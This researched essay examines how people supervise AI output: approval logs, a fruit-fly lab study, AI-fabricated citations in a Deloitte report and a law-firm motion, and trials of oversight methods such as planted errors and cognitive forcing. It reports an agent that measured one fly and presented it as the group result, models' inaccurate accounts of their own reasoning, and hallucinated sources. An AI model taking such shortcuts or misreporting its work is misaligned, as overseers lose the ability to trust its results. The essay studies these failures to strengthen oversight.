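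Anthropic interpreted similar behaviour differently in two publications. In February, the company wrote that experienced users who approve more automatically "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight". In August, it cited the spread of broad permission rules as a sign that manual review had become habitual. By then, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. The records fit both interpretations, and only the planted commands tested whether people read what they approved.

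Records of outcomes can help, but they also have limits. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automatic check. A model graded the harm, and people may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

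### Fieldwork in a fly laboratory

Watching supervisors work can reveal what approval records leave out, such as what the supervisors look at and what they ignore. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (July 2026, published by the research institute Data & Society), Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Its scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory work properly. Passi and Singh divide oversight into auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering the agent before it starts.

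Their clearest example of auditing involves videos of fruit flies moving around while a small light went on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across flies. It produced a tidy file with figures within the permitted margin of the right answer, and the scientists at first counted the task as a success. When they reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had measured one fly and used it to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average.

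Suppose three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second. Their average speed is 10, so an agent that measures only the middle fly gets the right answer. If the fastest fly moved at 22 instead, the average would be 12, but the agent would still report 10. Checking against an answer key would reveal the shortcut only in the second case. Experiments that score only final answers can therefore miss faulty methods that happen to give the right answer.

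But reading every step takes a lot of time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them. Asking the agents for a summary would be quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that models' accounts of their own reasoning are often incomplete or wrong.

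Live monitoring leaves even less time, so supervisors need signs they can read at a glance. The lead researcher used a graph of a fly's two front legs. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't move this way, something has already gone wrong in the analysis.

The graph can't expose every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The labels then no longer match the movements, but the program runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible, so a scientist who relied on it could trust a wrong analysis. The team usually ran the agents first and examined the results later, so the evidence here is about what a useful warning sign looks like.

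The scientists disagreed about how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made pieces of code. The project's supervisor worried that a very full prompt would "smuggle a solution" to the agent, so the test would measure the scientists' skill instead of the agent's. If ordinary users leave out the method, the agent may choose a bad one, but if they write out every detail, they lose much of the time they hoped to save. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt, and the maximal prompt cost more to run.

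These scientists had set aside time to look for failures. They still accepted the shortcut with the single fly at first, so a busy user who only wanted the result would probably have missed it. We can't tell from one laboratory how often that happens.

### Fabricated sources that passed review

Some failures become public because the work was important enough for other people to read closely. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. In a letter to the firm, the department said it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quote from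 a federal court judgment. Deloitte later admitted using AI to write it.

The report had passed through Deloitte and reached the department's website before Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, exposed the problem. According to Accounting Times, he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to colleagues. He could check these points against his own knowledge of the field, but a reader without that knowledge would have seen ordinary footnotes, as in Li and colleagues' example of the bibliography entry.

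The department had been raising the errors with Deloitte for some weeks when the two met on 5 September, so the errors were found within about two months of the report's date. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Finance Department learned of them only through the media, and the refund was A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract. A corrected version of the report appeared on 3 October, according to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The department replaced that version on 3 February 2026 with one containing further corrections.

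On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code and contained several inaccurate citations. "Hallucinations" are false content that a model has made up. According to Solicitor News (2026), the firm's rules required lawyers to verify anything written by AI, but they had not done so, and a secondary review also missed the errors.

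Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented the other side, raised the problem. They had a strong motive to check the citations and could compare them with published cases and statutes. According to Above the Law (2026), the partner responsible learned of the errors on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) dates the letter to 18 April, so the firm found out a week after filing. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the firm then reviewed its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it believed came from AI.

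Anyone at Deloitte could have searched for the papers, and Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers could have looked up the cases. More background knowledge would have helped, but neither check required it. The original reviewers may have stopped checking once the documents looked professional, or assumed a colleague had already checked the citations.

Both organisations blamed a failure to follow their procedures. Deloitte (2025) apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This may well be true, but it is also a convenient explanation, because it implies that the procedures were sound. It is less convincing for the law firm, where a second person did review the motion. That reviewer probably didn't look up every citation, since doing so should have exposed the false ones. A form recording that two people had reviewed the motion would have been accurate but falsely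 reassuring.

### Which failures become known

These cases show that fabricated material can pass professional review, but not how often it does. A failure becomes public only when someone checks the material against an outside reference and reports what they found, so false citations that no reader looks up go unreported.

Invented sources are also among the easiest errors for an outsider to prove. A search can show that a paper doesn't exist, but showing that an analyst chose a misleading comparison may take days. Suppose a thousand reports contain 50 invented sources and 500 misleading comparisons. If outsiders discover 40% of the invented sources but only 1% of the misleading comparisons, the public will hear of 20 invented sources and five misleading comparisons, a ratio of four to one when the true ratio is one to ten.

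Discovery times for known errors are misleading for a similar reason. A collection of recent errors can include those discovered within a week, but not those that will take five years to discover. The average delay among known errors is therefore shorter than the average for all errors that people will eventually discover, and some errors will never be discovered.

A rise in reported cases does not necessarily mean that reviewers are getting worse. Organisations may be using AI for more documents, or readers may have learned to look up citations. To calculate how often review fails, someone would have to check a random sample of reviewed documents, including ones nobody has complained about, against outside references.

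The hospital's complaints file has the same gap. A patient who takes the diabetes tablet with a morning cup of tea may have poor blood sugar readings for months. The doctor might change the dose or ask about diet, but neither the doctor nor the patient would have much reason to reread the leaflet.

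## Trials of ways to catch the supervisor's errors

Patients are unlikely to report the mistake about "tea", so the hospital has to catch it before the leaflet goes out. It could have the model ask what the word means, have the translator write her own version first, test her with planted errors or pay a second person to check. Researchers have tried most of these methods, though mainly on tasks other than translation.

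### Models that ask for missing information

A model can ask the supervisor a *clarifying question* before it starts work. For the diabetes leaflet, "Does 'tea' mean the drink or the evening meal?" would be enough, provided the model detects the ambiguity.

Models differ greatly in how often they ask the user for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on workplace tasks with information missing and gave them a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

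Agents also often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Of the agents' 609 questions, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. Four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, so all four attempts failed. The agent had succeeded when it was given the original request and asked nothing. Real users might give better answers, since the simulated ones often added details that were not in the task.

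Telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models with such instructions either questioned every request or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information. Their alternative is to reward models in training for questions whose answers make the correct result more likely.

People seem willing to answer a system's questions. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), health professionals queried clinical data in their own words, and the system asked for clarification on 24.8% of their questions. Only two of these exchanges remained unresolved, because the session ended. Answers can be very short. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), people answered a planning agent's questions from notes, and their median reply had 15 characters, not counting spaces. But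 users can't answer every question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software tasks, gives the example of asking a typical user about the internal state of a cache manager.

A good question can also make the supervisor less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, for instance whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement, for example a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

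| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they did not trust the assistant more in general. They accepted 60% of wrong recommendations when the error was in a part of the decision they had answered a question about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest answering a question makes that part feel settled. But those parts also matched the person's stated preference, which may have made them more appealing. The trial can't separate the two explanations.

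The researchers gave both groups the same number of errors, so the trial doesn't show that questions do more harm than good. In ordinary use, questions should make errors rarer. At the trial's acceptance rates, they would have to reduce wrong recommendations by at least a quarter before fewer were accepted.

A model can also restate the task before starting, but this helps only if the restatement includes the misunderstanding. "I will translate the leaflet into plain Polish" would not alert the translator, but "I will tell patients to take the tablet with a cup of tea" might. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues similarly, without a trial, that someone who sees only a high-level plan when approving an agent's work can't catch an error in the details of a step.

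### Judging before seeing the draft

If the translator writes her own line before seeing the model's Polish version, that version cannot influence hers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) included this precaution in an influential early trial of "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine for measures that make people think harder when making a decision.

In the trial, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

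For meals the AI got wrong, people working alone picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. This fell to 8% when the AI's suggestion appeared immediately and to 27% with the three forcing designs combined, so forcing recovered just under half of the loss. Over all meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%), probably because people also followed some of the AI's right answers less often. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the trial is not evidence that judging first works better than the other two. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions. On the full task, the benefit was clear only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

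Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forcing measures on 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none reduced the influence of the AI's recommendations. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's did not help in the heart-sound trial either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, but they still gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own in their final estimates, whether the AI's figure made their answer better or worse.

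Supervisors are sometimes right to move towards the AI's answer. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, a conflicting AI recommendation often led people to reconsider a decision they had made with limited information.

Whether a supervisor should keep her first answer when the AI disagrees depends on which of them is more likely to be right. Suppose she answers 80% of two-option questions correctly, the AI answers 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23% of questions, and she will be right in about one in six of those cases. If she always kept her first answer, she would mostly be rejecting good advice. If the accuracies were reversed, she would be right in about five in six. Making a first judgement therefore reveals disagreements, but resolving them may require an outside reference.

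Skill matters for numerical estimates too, because a supervisor much less accurate than the model would make its estimates worse by averaging them with her own. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) overstates the benefit of averaging when it argues that any weighted average of two independent judgements is on average more accurate than either alone. If two unbiased, independent estimates have average squared errors of *a* and *b*, with *a* the smaller, their simple average has an average squared error of (*a* + *b*)/4, which is smaller than *a* only if *b* is less than three times *a*.

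To limit the extra time, the translator could write her own version first for only one leaflet in twenty, chosen at random. The hospital could also use these leaflets to see how far her unaided versions differ from the ones she approves.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Suppose a colleague hides 20 errors in a batch of drafts and the translator catches 12. Her catch rate for planted errors is 60%. If she also corrects 30 real errors, and catches real errors at the same rate, the batch contained about

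30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

real errors, of which she missed 20.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the batch may have contained from 38 to 78 real errors. The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If she catches only 40% of the real errors, her 30 corrections would mean that the batch contained 75 and she missed 45. Planting more errors would narrow the interval but would not correct this bias.

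Airports have used the method for years. Their software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1.2 million of these tests from one European airport with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item for each standard deviation increase in score. However, officers found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images.

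Unrealistic images may explain part of that gap. Officers in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) judged 34% of planted images to be unrealistic in some way. They judged 65% unrealistic when the software placed the item among loose things in a tray, and 8% when it placed the item in a bag. The hospital could make its planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes the model has made.

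Comparing individuals takes many planted items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score affects someone's job. Under the formula they tested, multiplying the number of items by *k* changes a reliability of *r* to

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

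so reaching 0.8 would take about 170 items. Average scores also rose over the four years, which may reflect better detection or familiarity with repeated images.

Planted errors can also improve a search by making targets less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. They found it more often when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained it. When students looked for either of two letters and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Planting wrong doses might therefore help the translator spot wrong doses without helping her notice "tea".

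Planting errors in the hospital's leaflets is riskier than planting images at airports. Airport software can remove a planted image at once, but someone at the hospital has to take every missed error out of the leaflets before patients read them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. This would test the whole system of checks, including how it handles work that never reaches a person.

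### Comparing two reviewers

A second reviewer can catch some of what the first one misses, and the overlap between their corrections gives another estimate of the total number of errors. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose the translator finds 30 errors, a colleague finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The colleague found 18 of the translator's 30, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, there were 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40. Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain.

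Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers' findings works only if the errors one reviewer finds are no more likely than the others to be found by the second. In practice, both tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. Suppose a batch contains 40 easy errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 36 errors, with 26 in common, so together they find 46. The method gives a total of about 50, which would leave four errors unfound, but 34 remain.

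Sharing a draft makes this worse, because its Polish word for the drink can influence how both reviewers read "tea". The colleague's check would be more independent if she translated the Polish back into English without seeing the original.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. All of them missed the other seven, which were places where Litvak had deleted information. Comparing the reviewers' findings would not have revealed a kind of error that they all missed, and Litvak could count these only because he had planted them. He did not measure false alarms, and real papers may contain a different mix of errors.

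The evidence on pairs of people is less clear. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second searcher reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another in which a second searcher did not reduce them. The hospital would also have to pay for two reviews of each leaflet.

### Fixed passages for a moving standard

The hospital needs a fixed set of passages to check whether the translator still objects to "it is recommended that fluids be consumed", because planted errors would not show this. Several people could label 100 passages as acceptable or too official before seeing any machine's verdict. The hospital would then mix some into her ordinary work every few months. Unchanged models made it possible to correct for harsher voters on Chatbot Arena, and unchanged passages could make it possible to correct for changes in the translator's standards.

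The translator must not update the labels herself. Suppose the group labels 40 of the 100 passages too official in March, and by September she accepts 12 of those. Her agreement with the March labels has fallen from 100% to 88%. But if her view changed on two passages a month and she updated the labels each time, every monthly check would show 98% agreement and nobody would notice the drift. If the standard should change, for instance because patients prefer different wording, other people should approve new labels and keep the old ones for comparison.

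In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz describes a similar problem when models grade other models' output. Developers often ask a person to correct the grading model's scores. The person sees each score before forming an opinion, tends to agree with it and, when busy, approves it without checking. If developers then give the "corrected" scores to the grading model as examples, they reinforce the bias the person was meant to remove.

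Having people grade a separate set first avoids this anchoring, but Dietz warns that the work is slow and tedious, and that two graders may interpret the same criteria differently. Dietz prefers to have experts list the facts a good answer must contain and a model search the output for them. A pharmacist's list for the diabetes leaflet would include "with the evening meal", so the search should flag the Polish word for "tea". Dietz argues for this division of labour but does not report a trial of it.

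A fixed set also has to be large, because one person's judgements vary from day to day. The translator may start to recognise the passages, so the hospital would need to keep some in reserve.

### Accountability and working conditions

The hospital could instead try to make the translator more careful. Small payments for accuracy achieved little in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people helped them find more targets overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

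Concern about appearances can make people less accurate. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants with this concern followed an AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. The AI was right 85% of the time, while the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. Concern about appearances differs from being answerable for a missed error, but a translator whose manager judges her by her corrections might also change good sentences to show that she is doing her job.

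Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that organisations should support overseers instead of relying on their willpower. The paper draws on earlier research but reports no trial of its own. Some of its proposals have more direct evidence than others.

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the agent's | Trials with mixed results |
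| Plant errors in the agent's output | Airport records and search experiments |
| Order a break or retraining after missed planted errors | Mainly argued |
| Watch for shorter reviews or fewer disagreements | Mainly argued |
| Limit sessions and rotate people between tasks | Mainly argued |
| Have people regularly do the work without AI | Mainly argued |
| Keep reviewers separate from those who benefit from approval | Mainly argued |

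Mitchell and colleagues point out that planted errors, scheduled breaks and separate roles have an advantage over telling people to concentrate because they don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time. The translator doesn't have to notice that her attention is failing. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever the employer measures. If the hospital tracked review time, the translator could leave the page open without reading it.

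More checking can also wear people out. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth distinguishes between exhaustion, when people have too much to verify, and inattention, when they have too little to do. The two problems need almost opposite remedies. He cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight went with 12% more mental fatigue. He suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises and having people practise the tasks that AI has taken over, but he doesn't test either idea.

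### Whether people should do the routine checking

Some researchers would take people off routine review altogether. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI's advice less when it would help most. Himmelreich therefore argues that people who know this about themselves should commit in advance to defer to the AI.

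Several results support this view. People with AI did slightly worse than the AI alone in the first part of the heart-sound trial and in the logic test with ChatGPT. If only a quarter of a supervisor's replacement answers are right, as in the experiment on appearances, she would do better not to replace any. The view is strongest where the AI is clearly more accurate than the person and someone can measure the results, and it will apply to more tasks as models improve.

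But deferring to the AI still requires human judgement. People have to decide what counts as an error and how accurate the AI must be before others defer to it, then keep checking its accuracy against outside references. They can't use an accuracy score to decide whether the warning about fever belongs at the top of the wound-care leaflet. Mitchell and colleagues add that a "perfect" agent is not a realistic goal, partly because users' needs can conflict. They also argue that developers should not train models on reviewers' approvals without auditing those approvals independently.

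*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in between, where people "over the loop" set objectives and review overall performance instead of approving each decision. They can cover far more work but see harm to individuals late, so the book recommends keeping case-by-case approval where the stakes are high.

Instead of reading every sentence, the hospital translator could check every dose, maintain the fixed passages with her colleagues and audit a random tenth of the leaflets. The audit would estimate the error rate, but errors in the unaudited leaflets would still reach patients. Her successor would need to translate some leaflets without the model, or the hospital would eventually have nobody with enough practice to set the standard.
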